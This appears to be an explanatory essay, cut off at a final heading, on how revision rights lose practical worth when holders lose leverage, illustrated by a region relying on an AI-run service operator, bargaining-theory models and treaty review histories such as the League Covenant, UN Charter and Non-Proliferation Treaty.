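# Formal revision rights and the practical capacity to use them

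## What a revision right is and what it takes to use one

A revision right is a legal power to reopen, amend, end or decline to renew the terms of an agreement or an institution. Constitutions, treaties, leases and public contracts commonly contain one because the people who write them cannot foresee the conditions under which they will operate. A party that accepts a doubtful bargain often does so because such a right lets it seek better terms later if things turn out badly.

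Whether the holder of a revision right can obtain a change depends on its practical capacity as well as the text. Practical capacity consists of information, coordination, leverage (the ability to withhold something the other side wants or impose something it would rather avoid) and access to enforcement. A right is nominal if it is still legally valid but the holder can no longer use it to obtain a change. Advanced AI makes this distinction pressing because a community that lets AI systems do its work for some years may keep its right to renegotiate but lose most of its leverage.

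### The legal power and its forms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*, following the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, defines a legal power as the legally recognised ability to change legal positions, relations and norms. A party to a contract normally has an immunity against such changes, so nobody else can change the contract's terms without that party's consent. A revision right is an exception to this immunity that the parties agree on in advance, and the size of the exception depends on the form of the right.

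- Under a review clause, the parties must meet and reconsider the terms at a set time. A shop's lease may provide for a rent review every five years.
- An amendment procedure fixes whose consent a change needs. Under Article V of the United States Constitution, three quarters of the states must ratify an amendment.
- With expiry and renewal, the terms end on a date unless the parties extend them, as with a ten-year broadcasting licence.
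- A right of exit lets one party leave. Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union gives member states this right.
- An option lets one party impose a change whose content the parties settled earlier. A tenant may hold an option to buy the building at a price fixed when the lease began.

The holder of an option or an exit right can act alone. A bare review clause is much weaker, because the other side keeps nearly all of its immunity from change. It must negotiate, but it may refuse any new terms. The outcome then depends on the default rule, which determines what applies if a review produces no agreement. If the old terms continue, a party that prefers them can keep them by refusing to agree.

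### A region and its operator

Suppose a region hands its public services (water, buses, hospital scheduling, benefit payments) to an operator, a company that runs them with AI systems. The operator takes an agreed share of the yearly gains and the region keeps the rest. In year ten the contract comes up for review, and either side may propose new terms.

When the region signs the contract, it still employs the engineers, dispatchers and clerks who ran the services the week before, and it could take the work back within months. By year ten the review clause is unchanged, but those people have retired or moved away, the records are on the operator's machines, and hardly anyone under thirty-five has ever run a water network.

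### From the right to a result

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) traces how an injury becomes a legal dispute. Someone must perceive that an experience has harmed them (naming), hold another party responsible (blaming), and ask that party for a remedy (claiming). Using a revision right takes five steps. The first three loosely correspond to these stages: noticing that the terms have gone wrong, agreeing on a demand, and reaching the forum. The last two are having leverage and getting the result carried out.

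Noticing is hard, especially when the operator compiles the figures on the yearly gains. Felstiner and colleagues give the example of shipyard workers who took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became a ground for compensation only when the workers stopped taking this for granted. Kritzer, who built on their work, calls this hurdle the "recognition barrier". A region that doesn't know how cheaply the operator now runs the buses is in much the same position.

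The region must next settle on a demand. Its people may want different things, with commuters asking for lower fares, hospitals for more staff and the treasury for a larger share of the gains. An operator facing all three demands can grant whichever costs it least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) reports a test from the philosophers Lovett and Pettit for when separate people can act together. They form a "capable team" only if they are aware of one another's intentions and have an obvious strategy for acting jointly. The entry's example is a pair of muggers, but town councils that want to act together must meet the same two conditions.

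The region then has to reach the forum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a citizen whom nobody would stop from voting, but who lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. Similarly, the region might miss a short notice period or be unable to pay for arbitration. Many grievances never get this far because people voice them to friends, as Felstiner and colleagues observe, and not to the party they blame.

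The region needs leverage when it negotiates a revision. In *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison quotes Thomas Jefferson on Virginia, where the judges and the executive depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. Jefferson thought they were unlikely to oppose the legislature and would fail if they did. A region whose payroll and water supply run on the operator's systems has a similar problem in opposing the operator.

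Even a concession has little effect until someone carries it out. According to Madison, Pennsylvania's legislature occasionally changed judges' salaries even though the state constitution required them to be fixed. Similarly, an operator might agree to take a smaller share of the gains but continue to calculate those gains itself.

The right is only nominal if the region cannot get past every one of the five steps. If the region gets past each step four times in five, given that it got past the one before, it obtains a change about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These figures are only an illustration, and multiplying them hides how the steps affect one another. A council that knows it has no leverage has little reason to pay for auditors, so it also stops noticing problems. An operator that expects a serious challenge in year ten may offer better terms in year nine, in which case the right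 improves the terms without anyone using it.

The early steps probably deserve more attention than they get. Felstiner and colleagues hold that most injuries never lead to a claim, while reformers concentrate on the late stages by waiving court fees and setting up small claims courts. They suspect that such help goes mainly to people who had already reached those stages, and so may widen the inequality it is meant to reduce. By the same reasoning, paying for the region's lawyers in year ten does not help if the region has not noticed anything wrong.

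### When the terms stay the same

Year ten passes and the contract continues unchanged, but an outsider cannot tell from this alone why. The region may have been unable to use its right, it may have reviewed the terms and chosen to keep them, or it may have asked for more with a poor case that the operator rejected for good reasons. The right is nominal only if the region was unable to use it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes Amartya Sen's similar comparison of fasting and starving, in which two people may be equally undernourished although one of them chose not to eat.

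A region's statement that it is satisfied is weak evidence that it leaves its revision right unused out of contentment rather than inability. Sen documented that people living in deprivation may lower their expectations to cope, and philosophers of liberty have long worried about the contented slave, whose satisfaction hardly shows that he is free.

It works better to compare people who know they have been harmed with people who don't. Felstiner and colleagues imagine a population in which 30 percent of those exposed to some level of radiation will develop cancer, but only 10 percent of the exposed group know they are ill. Some of the others must be ill without knowing it. If the people who know have more schooling than the rest, and schooling doesn't affect who gets cancer, it presumably affects who notices.

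The same design would work for twenty regions with near-identical contracts. An independent auditor would first use the accounts to identify which regions are getting a bad deal. If, among those, the regions with their own engineers and analysts ask for a review more often, the others probably stay silent because they lack the capacity to ask. If both groups ask equally often, it becomes more plausible that the silent regions are content, although a barrier common to all the regions could produce the same pattern.

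This has limits. The sociologists themselves warn that asking people about symptoms changes what they notice. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, add that many unperceived injuries will never be recorded. That is a serious difficulty if the operator holds the only records, and a one-off treaty or contract may have no comparable cases.

A refusal on the merits depends on the facts, so a stronger case would have received a different answer. Evidence of this includes written reasons, a decision-maker who gains nothing by refusing, and a history in which some requests succeeded. The lack of a reply is poor evidence of a considered judgment, though Felstiner and colleagues count delay as a rejection when the claimant takes it for resistance. In many reviews there is no judge, and the operator refuses because it is better off refusing. Such a refusal is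 evidence of leverage, but not of whether the request was fair.

### Liberty and what it is worth

Political thinkers have long written about the gap between having a right and being able to use it. Madison thought experience had shown that marking the limits of each branch of government precisely in a constitution was not enough. He thought the weaker branches needed more than these "parchment barriers" to defend them against the stronger.

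One of Madison's two examples involved an actual review, by Pennsylvania's council of censors, which met in 1783 and 1784 to examine, among other things, whether the branches of government had kept to the constitution. It found that the legislature had flagrantly violated it, and both factions on the council accepted most of the facts. Two states are a small sample, Madison chose them while arguing for a new federal constitution, and he allowed that the pressures of war caused some of the breaches. Still, the council had no difficulty noticing the violations. Madison drew his lesson about written limits, but it also applies to reviews, since a body that finds a breach still needs some way to end it.

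In his 1981 lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls addressed the complaint by radical democrats and socialists that equal liberties may prove "merely formal", because people with more wealth and responsibility can steer legislation in their favor. He distinguished liberty from the worth of liberty. The basic liberties are a framework of legally protected paths and opportunities that is the same for every citizen. Ignorance and poverty leave this framework intact but reduce its worth, meaning its usefulness to the person.

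Rawls conceded that this is only a definition and settles nothing of substance. He added a substantive guarantee for the political liberties alone. Their worth must be roughly equal for everyone, so that each citizen has a fair chance to hold office and influence political decisions. Otherwise, he thought, just institutions were unlikely to arise or to last. William Edmundson, in *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?* (2020), complains that Rawls never set out the reasoning for this guarantee clearly. Still, a fairly direct argument supports something like it for revision rights. A revision right is how its holder defends all the other terms, so if it loses worth, those terms are at risk too.

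Other writers hold that legal permission alone is not full freedom. For Sen and his followers, real freedom to do something means having all the means it requires. Philippe Van Parijs, in The Brussels Times' *Yes, freedom! But true freedom, freedom for all*, traces his own version to the French socialist Louis Blanc, who wrote in 1845 that freedom consists in the power to exercise one's faculties as well as in the right granted. Gough (1996), in *Justifying Basic Income?*, explains that Van Parijs requires three things of a free society: well-enforced rights, self-ownership, and the greatest possible opportunity for each person to do what she might want to do. Real freedom differs from formal freedom only in requiring this opportunity.

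Much of this disagreement is about words, and Rawls's wording is more convenient for revision rights because it separates having a right from what the right is worth. A court that has to decide whether the region still has its review clause will correctly answer yes, even if the clause is worth little.

A more substantive dispute is over whether the cause of an inability matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to most defenders of negative liberty the view that a person locked in a house by someone else is unfree to leave, while a person trapped by a snowdrift is merely unable to. The region's right is equally nominal whether the operator hid the accounts or the engineers grew old and retired. The cause still matters for the remedy, because a court can order the operator to open its books but can't reverse the engineers' ageing.

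### Terms that the powerful could change

So far the party without capacity has been the beneficiary, whom the right should protect. The operator may still be able to change the terms. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that a society can count as locked in even if its rulers could change their views and alter the arrangement: "it's just that they won't". He regards such societies as some of the central cases of lock-in, and defining it as a state that nobody can escape would leave them out. He is writing about whole civilisations, including ones where AI systems enforce a constitution indefinitely, but the point also applies to a single contract, whose terms can be entirely revisable in fact even though the beneficiary has no way to revise them.

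A generous operator might raise the region's share every year without being asked. The region would be better off, but it would still depend on the operator's goodwill. Philosophers in the republican tradition would say that the operator dominates the region, just as a husband with unchecked legal power over his wife dominates her even if he is kind.

MacAskill takes his preferred definition of lock-in from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). A feature of the world becomes locked in when notable uncertainty about its long-run outcome gives way to a much smaller set of realistic possibilities. The paper is about the long-term future of humanity, but the definition is useful for a contract because it distinguishes the date of lock-in from the date of the review. In year one, nobody can say how the region's review will go. If the region lets its last engineers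 leave in year six and has no other way to run the services, most of that uncertainty disappears then, four years before the review.

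## Bargaining theory: what a review clause is worth when fallbacks change

Once the region's last engineers have left, its review clause is worth less than at signing, and bargaining theory offers a way to estimate how much less. The theory predicts how two parties divide a gain they can only produce together. Its prediction depends heavily on each party's fallback, what that party gets if the negotiation fails.

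### The Nash bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash assumed that a reasonable bargain meets four conditions. Neither party could gain more without the other losing, and parties in identical positions get the same. The outcome does not depend on the units used to measure each party's benefit, and it does not change if a division the parties would not have chosen is removed from the options. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the division that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks.

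Write G for the yearly gain, r for the region's fallback and o for the operator's. If the region gets x, the operator gets G − x, and the parties choose x to maximise

(x − r)(G − x − o).

Suppose the yearly gain from working together is 100. At signing, the region could clear 30 a year by running the services with its own staff, and the operator could earn 20 by using its machines elsewhere. If the region gets x, the product of the amounts each party receives above its fallback is (x − 30)(80 − x). This is zero at 30, the least the region would accept, and at 80, the most the operator would give up. It is largest halfway between them, so the region gets 55 and the operator 45. Each party gets its fallback plus half of the 50 that working together yields beyond the two fallbacks combined.

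By year ten, the region could get only 5 on its own, while the operator has found other customers and could earn 60 without the region. The product becomes (x − 5)(40 − x), and the same clause now gives the region 22.5 and the operator 77.5.

In general the region gets x = (G + r − o)/2, so each unit of change in either fallback moves its share by half a unit. Of the 32.5 that the region loses, 12.5 comes from the decline of its own fallback and 20 from the improvement in the operator's. Even a region that had kept every engineer would get only 35 in year ten. Keeping them would still improve the region's terms by up to 12.5 a year, so a standby team that costs more than this doesn't pay for itself through bargaining alone.

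As Kibris (2008) explains in a survey of bargaining rules, the theory reduces a negotiation to the payoffs that the parties could reach and the payoffs they get if they disagree. Under this theory, the wording of a review clause matters only if it changes one of these sets of payoffs.

The region's 22.5 is also less than the 30 it could have had in year one with no contract. It has no reason to walk away, because walking away now yields 5. Mohseni (2026) applies Nash's solution to humans and AI systems in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, and stresses that bargaining guarantees a party its fallback at the time of the negotiation, which can be lower than what it had before the parties met.

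Fallbacks also depend on what the parties can do to each other. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's theory to cover threats. Suppose the region can threaten to revoke the operator's permits, which would cost the operator 30 and the region 10. If the operator believes the threat, the fallbacks become −5 for the region and 30 for the operator, and the region gets 32.5 instead of 22.5. A threat improves the region's terms whenever carrying it out would hurt the operator more than the region. Ten years earlier, the region could have threatened to take the services back. An operator that runs the water supply can make threats too.

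An equal split of the surplus is a convenient benchmark, but it may well overstate the region's share. A common variant of Nash's rule weights the two sides' gains unequally to represent bargaining power. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher raises the risk that the talks collapse. The more risk-averse player gets the smaller share. A region that would lose its hospital scheduling probably has more to fear from a collapse than a company with many customers.

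### What applies if the review fails

So far, we have assumed that the parties separate if they fail to agree. Under many contracts, the old terms instead continue until both sides agree on new ones. The choice of default rule matters a great deal when the gain grows.

Suppose the contract gives the region a fixed 55 a year instead of a percentage, and the annual gain rises from 100 to 1,000 as the operator's systems improve tenfold. The operator keeps the other 945, and the region calls for a review.

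| Default rule | Region's fallback | Operator's fallback | Region gets | Operator gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old terms continue | 55 | 945 | 55 | 945 |
| Terms lapse, operator hardly needs the region | 5 | 950 | 27.5 | 972.5 |
| Terms lapse, operator still needs the region | 5 | 500 | 252.5 | 747.5 |

If the old terms continue, the fallbacks add up to 1,000, so there is no surplus to divide and the operator does not need to concede anything.

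If the terms lapse, the result depends on how much the operator could earn without the region. If it could earn 950 by moving its systems elsewhere, it would lose only 50 by leaving, while the region would be left with 5. Expiry then halves the region's income. Even skilful negotiators could not restore the old income of 55, because capturing the entire surplus of 45 would bring the region to only 50. If the operator's fallback is 500 instead, half of what it makes depends on something only the region supplies, perhaps sites, permits or customers, and the region gets more than four times its old payment.

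With an equal split, the break-even point is an operator's fallback of 895. Expiry therefore helps a party only if the other side still needs that party.

### Who writes the proposal

In 1978 many American school districts put their budgets to a public vote, and voters could only accept or reject the proposed figure. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed this arrangement in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. An official such as a school superintendent, whom they call the setter, wants the largest budget that will pass. If voters reject the proposal, spending goes to a level fixed by law, often zero or last year's amount.

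Suppose a voter would ideally spend 60 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If rejection means a budget of 40, the setter can get 80 approved, because 80 is no further from 60 than 40 is. If rejection means a budget of zero, the setter can get 120. The worse the fallback is for the voter, the more spending the setter can get approved. Romer and Rosenthal prove this for a whole electorate, as long as the legal fallback is below what the median voter wants. If the fallback is above that level, the setter can't raise spending.

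This is bargaining in which the proposer takes the entire surplus. If the operator can make the region a single final offer when the terms lapse, the region gets 5 or slightly more, even when the operator's own fallback is only 500. To do better than its old 55 in that case, the region has to win more than about a tenth of the surplus of 495, so it must be able to make counter-offers and wait for an answer.

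Romer and Rosenthal saw the implication for expiry dates. To get rid of unnecessary programmes, Congress was considering legislation that would require federal programmes to be reauthorised at least every five years and reviewed from a base of zero. Going beyond their formal results, Romer and Rosenthal suggested that this could strengthen the agencies it was meant to discipline. Committees swamped with reviews would have little time to draft alternatives, and no majority would let an essential service lose all its funding, so an agency could ask for a large budget. For important services, they thought a fallback above zero would control spending better. Water and hospital scheduling are surely services of this kind.

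Oregon later provided a test of the theory. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its proposal often had to fall back on very little money or none. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. According to Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, this sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal had devised the theory themselves, and the evidence comes from one state and one kind of spending, but a change in the default rule is well suited to testing it.

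Continuation protects different parties in different cases, so it is not necessarily the safe choice. In Oregon it protected voters from a proposer who wanted more of their money, but in the 1,000 example it protects an operator from a region that wants a larger share of a gain that has grown.

A default may also give less protection if the proposer can come back with another proposal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the previous vote. She gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default was, even though the voters are sophisticated and she can't commit to future proposals. The result needs a rich set of possible policies, as when voters divide money among themselves, so it is more worrying for a region whose towns vote separately on the operator's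 offers than for one with a single negotiator. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, concedes that the original model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics, and one restriction is that it stops after a single vote.

### Hold-up

The fallbacks in these examples change between signing and review, often because one party has invested in the relationship. That party then risks what economists call hold-up, where the other party resets the price and takes the value of that investment.

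Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*. A supplier can spend $8k adapting a piece of equipment to one customer. This raises the equipment's value to that customer from $10k to $22k but is useless to anyone else. The adaptation is worth making because it adds $12k of value for $8k. But once the supplier has spent the money, the customer can offer $1k, and the supplier will accept because it loses $7k by accepting and $8k by refusing. A supplier who foresees this never adapts the equipment.

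The same problem arises with a less ruthless customer. If the two split the value equally after the work is done, the supplier gets $11k, which leaves $3k after the $8k it spent. Had it done nothing, it would have received half of $10k, or $5k. The supplier still doesn't adapt, because it would bear the whole cost of adapting and get only half of the added value.

A price fixed in advance at $15k doesn't help either. The supplier would collect $15k with or without the adaptation, so it would not adapt the equipment, and the customer would refuse to sign because it would expect to pay $15k for something worth $10k. Giving the customer an option to buy at $15k works better, because the customer would buy only adapted equipment and the supplier would earn $7k by adapting. In theory, renegotiation removes this protection if the customer can let the option lapse and then name its own price, because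 it will offer $1k again. In laboratory experiments, however, people invest more often than this reasoning predicts.

Yao and colleagues cite earlier theory in which options and damages for breach still work under renegotiation if the investment raises the investor's own value. But when the benefit goes to the other side, as it does here, a contract open to renegotiation may be no better than no contract.

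The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986), and later Hart and John Moore (1988), studied this problem through incomplete contracts, which leave out contingencies that the parties can't foresee or that a court couldn't verify. In Grossman and Hart's account, whoever owns an asset decides how to use it in every situation the contract omits, so ownership shapes the fallbacks in any later negotiation. It therefore matters that the region's records are on the operator's machines. The contract may promise the region access to the records, but in a dispute about something the contract doesn't mention, the operator decides what happens to the machines.

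Either party can be exposed to hold-up. The region becomes vulnerable when it rebuilds its hospitals around the operator's software and lets its own staff go. Once an operator has buried sensors in the region's pipes, the region can call a review and demand most of the savings. A strong revision right may therefore discourage the investment that would have produced the gains, and a region that insists on one should expect a lower share or a more cautious operator.

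### The commitment problem

Even when both sides can see in year one that the operator will be stronger in year ten, they sometimes can't agree on terms that account for this, because the operator can't credibly promise not to use its later strength. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

Political scientists developed the idea to explain war. Wars are costly, so there should always be some settlement that leaves both sides better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers was that a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself to keep today's terms, so its declining rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

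Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the same mechanism underlies several cases that look different. Two parties divide a stream of benefits. Neither can commit to a future division, but each can act now to lock in a share, which destroys some of the total. The amounts they can lock in change over time. Bargaining breaks down if the amount one party can lock in grows by more than the present bargaining surplus, which is what peaceful cooperation yields beyond what both parties together could lock in today.

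In an invented example, the region and the operator divide a gain of 100 a year over two ten-year terms, or 2,000 in all. If the region cancels now, it secures 70 a year for the full twenty years, or 1,400. The operator then makes 10 a year, or 200, and the remaining 400 is lost. If the region stays, the operator will be able to secure 95 a year for itself in the second term. The most it can credibly offer the region is therefore everything in the first term and 5 a year in the second. That comes to 1,050, which is less than 1,400, so the region cancels. Yet a steady 75–25 split would have left both better off, with 1,500 for the region and 500 for the operator. The amount the operator can lock in grows by 750, from 200 to 950, which is more than the surplus of 400.

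The original example has a milder outcome. With a fallback of 30, the region could secure only 600 over twenty years, and the operator can easily offer more. The operator can also compensate the region early. If both sides expect the review to cut the region's share to 22.5, the region can ask for 87.5 a year in the first term, which brings its average back to 55. This depends on the gain staying near 100. If everyone expects it to reach 1,000 a year in the second term, an operator that makes 100 a year in the first can't pay the region a fair part of that in advance unless it can borrow against future profits.

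Revolutions are a close political parallel. In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon gives the example of a theory by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the poor are strong only for a time, perhaps because they happen to be organised. The rich would gladly promise redistribution to avoid a revolution, but they can't commit to keep paying once the poor lose that strength. A population that AI systems have not yet replaced at work may be in a similar position, with leverage now and good reason to doubt that later governments or companies will honour promises made under its pressure.

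Keeping one's leverage can be expensive as well. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower seems to have thought that deterrence would work, but he was concerned that the country would have to pay for it every year without end.

### Small concessions that add up

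In the examples above, power shifts for reasons outside the negotiation, but it can also shift because of what the parties agree. A region that hands over its dispatch room at one review has a worse fallback at the next.

Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models this with two states dividing a territory. In each round state 1 proposes a division, and state 2 either accepts or goes to war. State 1's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it held in the previous round. State 2 never fights in the model, even though each concession weakens it, provided that small transfers of territory cause only small changes in military strength. Each time, state 1 demands as much as it can without making war the better choice for state 2.

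In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. State 1 then gains a share c(1 − δ)² of the territory each round, where c is the cost of war to state 2 and δ is the weight both states put on the next round relative to the current one. If a war costs as much as one round's benefit from the whole territory and δ is 0.9, state 1 takes 1 percent per round. If the two start with equal shares, state 2 has nothing left after fifty rounds. If territory did not affect military strength, state 1 would take 10 percent at once and then stop. Looking ahead makes state 2 resist harder and give up less each round, but the concessions continue until it has no territory left.

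Whether the process stops depends on how steeply strength rises with territory. If strength is not very sensitive to territory, the party that retreats loses power slowly and minds each further loss more than the last, so the division settles. With the same numbers but half the sensitivity, the process stops when state 1 holds 70 percent of the territory. If strength is highly sensitive, a small initial advantage grows until the weaker side has almost nothing.

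For the region, the equivalent is how much of its fallback a small team can preserve. If ten engineers could restart the water network in an emergency, the region can hand over a good deal and still stop before it loses its fallback. If running the network takes at least two hundred people, the region loses its fallback fairly abruptly as its staff falls below that number. Billing, dispatch and maintenance records may each go to the operator at a separate review, and cancelling the contract over any one of them would look absurd.

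A sudden jump in power changes the prediction. If one more concession would hand over something like a mountain pass, state 2 may fight instead. In Fearon's version, any jump can have this effect if the states are patient enough. Powell objects that this holds only because patience makes the cost of war negligible in the model. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of all benefits, only a large jump can lead to war. If that fraction is a fifth, state 1's chance of winning must rise by at least 25 percentage points. The region would then see the danger of handing over its last control room but accept most of the earlier steps.

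In Fearon's basic model, state 1 redraws the border on its own, and the other state must accept the change or fight. He conjectures that if changes required both sides' consent, any division would last as long as neither side preferred war to it. A region that fears gradual loss may therefore be better off with contract terms that are hard to reopen, because each review also gives the operator a chance to ask for a little more.

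### What the models leave out

These models mostly assume that both sides know the size of the gain and each other's fallbacks, so they don't cover how a party notices that the terms have gone wrong.

They also assume that people care only about what they receive. In practice, an old contract can serve as a benchmark for what each party feels entitled to, and residents who have had 55 for ten years may angrily reject 22.5 even though their alternative is 5. If the operator expects this, it will offer more. But with a fallback of 60 and a gain of 100, it won't pay more than 40, however indignant the region is. It would go back to 55 only if it cared about fairness for its own sake.

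Fearon and Powell mostly write about states, which have no court above them, but the region and its operator do have one. A court can stop the operator from taking over the dispatch room between reviews, and it can enforce a payment schedule agreed in year one. Powell compares such settlements to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit if the loser has to obey the ruling. But if the contract says only that the parties shall review the share, the judge has no figure to impose, and the result again depends on each side's fallback.

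Reputation should also help the region, but only while the operator still wants new customers. An operator that serves two hundred regions will hesitate to impose harsh terms on one of them if the others are watching. Tingley notes that laboratory games and studies of international relations often link a greater likelihood of future dealings with more cooperation. But Fearon's *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* separates two stages, in which states first bargain over a deal and then have to enforce it. Expecting a long relationship makes cheating less attractive, but it also gives each side a reason to hold out for better terms, since those terms will bind it for longer.

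Even a very weak party usually keeps some nuisance value. Fearon mentions the political scientist Paul Kecskemeti's observation that defeated countries often keep some bargaining power after their armies are gone, because enforcing every last demand isn't worth it to the winner. For the same reason, the region may win minor requests for decades without coming close to a new division of the gain.

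Finally, the region is not a single person, so it may have neither the single fallback nor the single interest that Nash's formula assumes. Powell works out a case in which two states would both prefer peace, but one government goes to war anyway because winning improves its chances of staying in office and its domestic rivals can't credibly promise to compensate it for stepping aside. The government prefers a larger share of a smaller total. A regional council might similarly accept poor terms from an operator that provides jobs in the councillors' own districts, or reject good terms because a public quarrel wins votes.

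## Treaty histories: review clauses that failed, lapsed or worked

Treaties show how revision rights work where no court can impose new terms. Each of the six treaties below gave some states a right to reopen the terms, or to have someone else call for reopening them. The states that held these rights had very different results, even though the old terms nearly always stayed in force if the parties didn't agree on new ones.

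### Article 19 of the League Covenant

Article 19 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, which came into force in January 1920, allowed the League's Assembly to "advise the reconsideration by Members of the League of treaties which have become inapplicable". Any member could ask for such advice, but the parties to the treaty did not have to follow it. The Covenant also generally required unanimous decisions, so a state that gained from an old treaty could probably block even the advice.

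Bolivia made the first attempt in November 1920, when it asked the Assembly to take up the revision of the 1904 treaty that had ceded to Chile the coast Bolivia lost in war. Chile objected. In 1921 a committee of three jurists concluded that the request was out of order as submitted, because only the parties to a treaty could modify it. The Assembly could advise them to reconsider the treaty, but only if conditions had changed so radically that nobody could reasonably apply it any more, or if existing conditions endangered peace. Bolivia did not press the matter to a vote.

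In 1929, treaties from the previous century still exempted many foreigners from Chinese courts, and China asked the Assembly to set up a committee on how to make Article 19 effective. The Assembly responded with a resolution confirming that a member could put a request for advice on the agenda, which gave China little that it didn't already have. The League never gave advice under Article 19 before it dissolved in 1946.

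Bolivia could offer Chile little that Chile valued as much as the coast. The 1904 treaty is still in force, and in 2018 the International Court of Justice found that Chile had no obligation to negotiate over Bolivia's access to the sea. China had more leverage and got much of what it wanted without help from Article 19. Boycotts hurt British and Japanese trade in the 1920s, and between 1928 and 1930 the main trading powers accepted China's right to set its own tariffs. In January 1943 the United States and Britain gave up their exemption from Chinese courts, when they needed China as an ally against Japan.

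### Article 109(3) of the United Nations Charter

At the San Francisco conference of 1945, many smaller states disliked the veto that the Charter gave the five permanent members of the Security Council. Article 109(3) was a concession to them. If no conference to review the Charter had met before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, the proposal to hold one would automatically go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven of the eleven members the Council then had could call the conference, and no permanent member could veto the decision.

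The smaller states used this right. In November 1955 the Assembly decided that a review conference should be held "at an appropriate time" and asked a committee of all the member states to consider the date and arrangements. The Security Council concurred in December, with the Soviet Union voting against. The committee repeatedly postponed the question, and the conference has still not met.

Article 109 also requires all five permanent members to ratify any change that a conference recommends, which made it hard for the smaller states to secure changes. A conference would have brought the permanent members into negotiations but given them no reason to concede anything. States that expected them to refuse had little reason to spend effort on setting a date for one.

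Numbers did help the smaller states in 1963. As former colonies joined the United Nations, the Assembly voted that year to enlarge the Council from eleven seats to fifteen. France and the Soviet Union voted against the change, and Britain and the United States abstained. All the permanent members nevertheless ratified it by August 1965, presumably because they did not want to be seen blocking the new majority over a change that left their vetoes intact. The enlargement went through the Charter's ordinary amendment procedure, without a review conference.

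Campaigners, including the Article 109 Coalition, are now pressing for the conference that the Assembly promised in 1955. Under Article 109(1), two thirds of the Assembly (129 of 193 members) and any nine members of the Council can call one. Any permanent member could veto the conference's results, but not the conference itself. The campaign's best hope is probably to make it embarrassing for the permanent members to refuse, as the new members did in the 1960s, but accepting a weaker veto would be a much bigger concession than accepting four extra seats was.

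### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, and all other parties renounce nuclear weapons. In exchange, the five agreed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The parties hold a review conference about every five years, but the strongest revision right was in Article X(2). It required a conference, twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force, to decide by a majority of the parties whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

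The non-nuclear states had an overwhelming majority, so they could decide in 1995 how long to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some proposed renewing it for twenty-five years at a time, which would have given the nuclear states a recurring reason to show progress on disarmament. South Africa suggested linking a permanent extension to a stronger review process and a set of disarmament principles.

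They had leverage because the nuclear states badly wanted to make the treaty permanent, preferably without a divisive vote. But threatening to let it lapse would have helped them little, consistent with Nash's theory of threats, because most of them wanted their own neighbours to remain bound by it. More than a hundred states backed a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension, so the nuclear states already had a majority.

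On 11 May 1995 the conference extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely without a vote. The non-nuclear states got a stronger review process, a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and a list of principles that included completing a treaty to ban nuclear tests by 1996. China tested a nuclear device a few days later. States signed a test ban in September 1996, but it has never entered into force. Negotiations to ban the production of nuclear material for weapons have not begun, and the Middle East zone has not been established.

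The review conferences continued, but the treaty's survival no longer depended on them. The parties agreed on further steps towards disarmament in 2000 and 2010, while the conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed substantive document. The treaty would likewise continue whether or not the parties agreed on anything at the conference scheduled for April and May 2026 in New York.

A non-nuclear state can still leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, but leaving is likely to worry its neighbours more than it worries the nuclear states. North Korea, the only state to have announced its withdrawal, did so in 2003 and went on to build nuclear weapons. Instead of leaving, a large group of dissatisfied states wrote a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. It took effect in January 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

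The non-nuclear states may have given up less in 1995 than it appears. A fixed period would have preserved a date on which they could refuse to renew the treaty. But if most of them would have renewed it every time for their own security, the nuclear states would have known this and had little reason to offer concessions for each renewal. The states that lost most were the minority that really were willing to let the treaty end.

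### Japan's treaties of 1858

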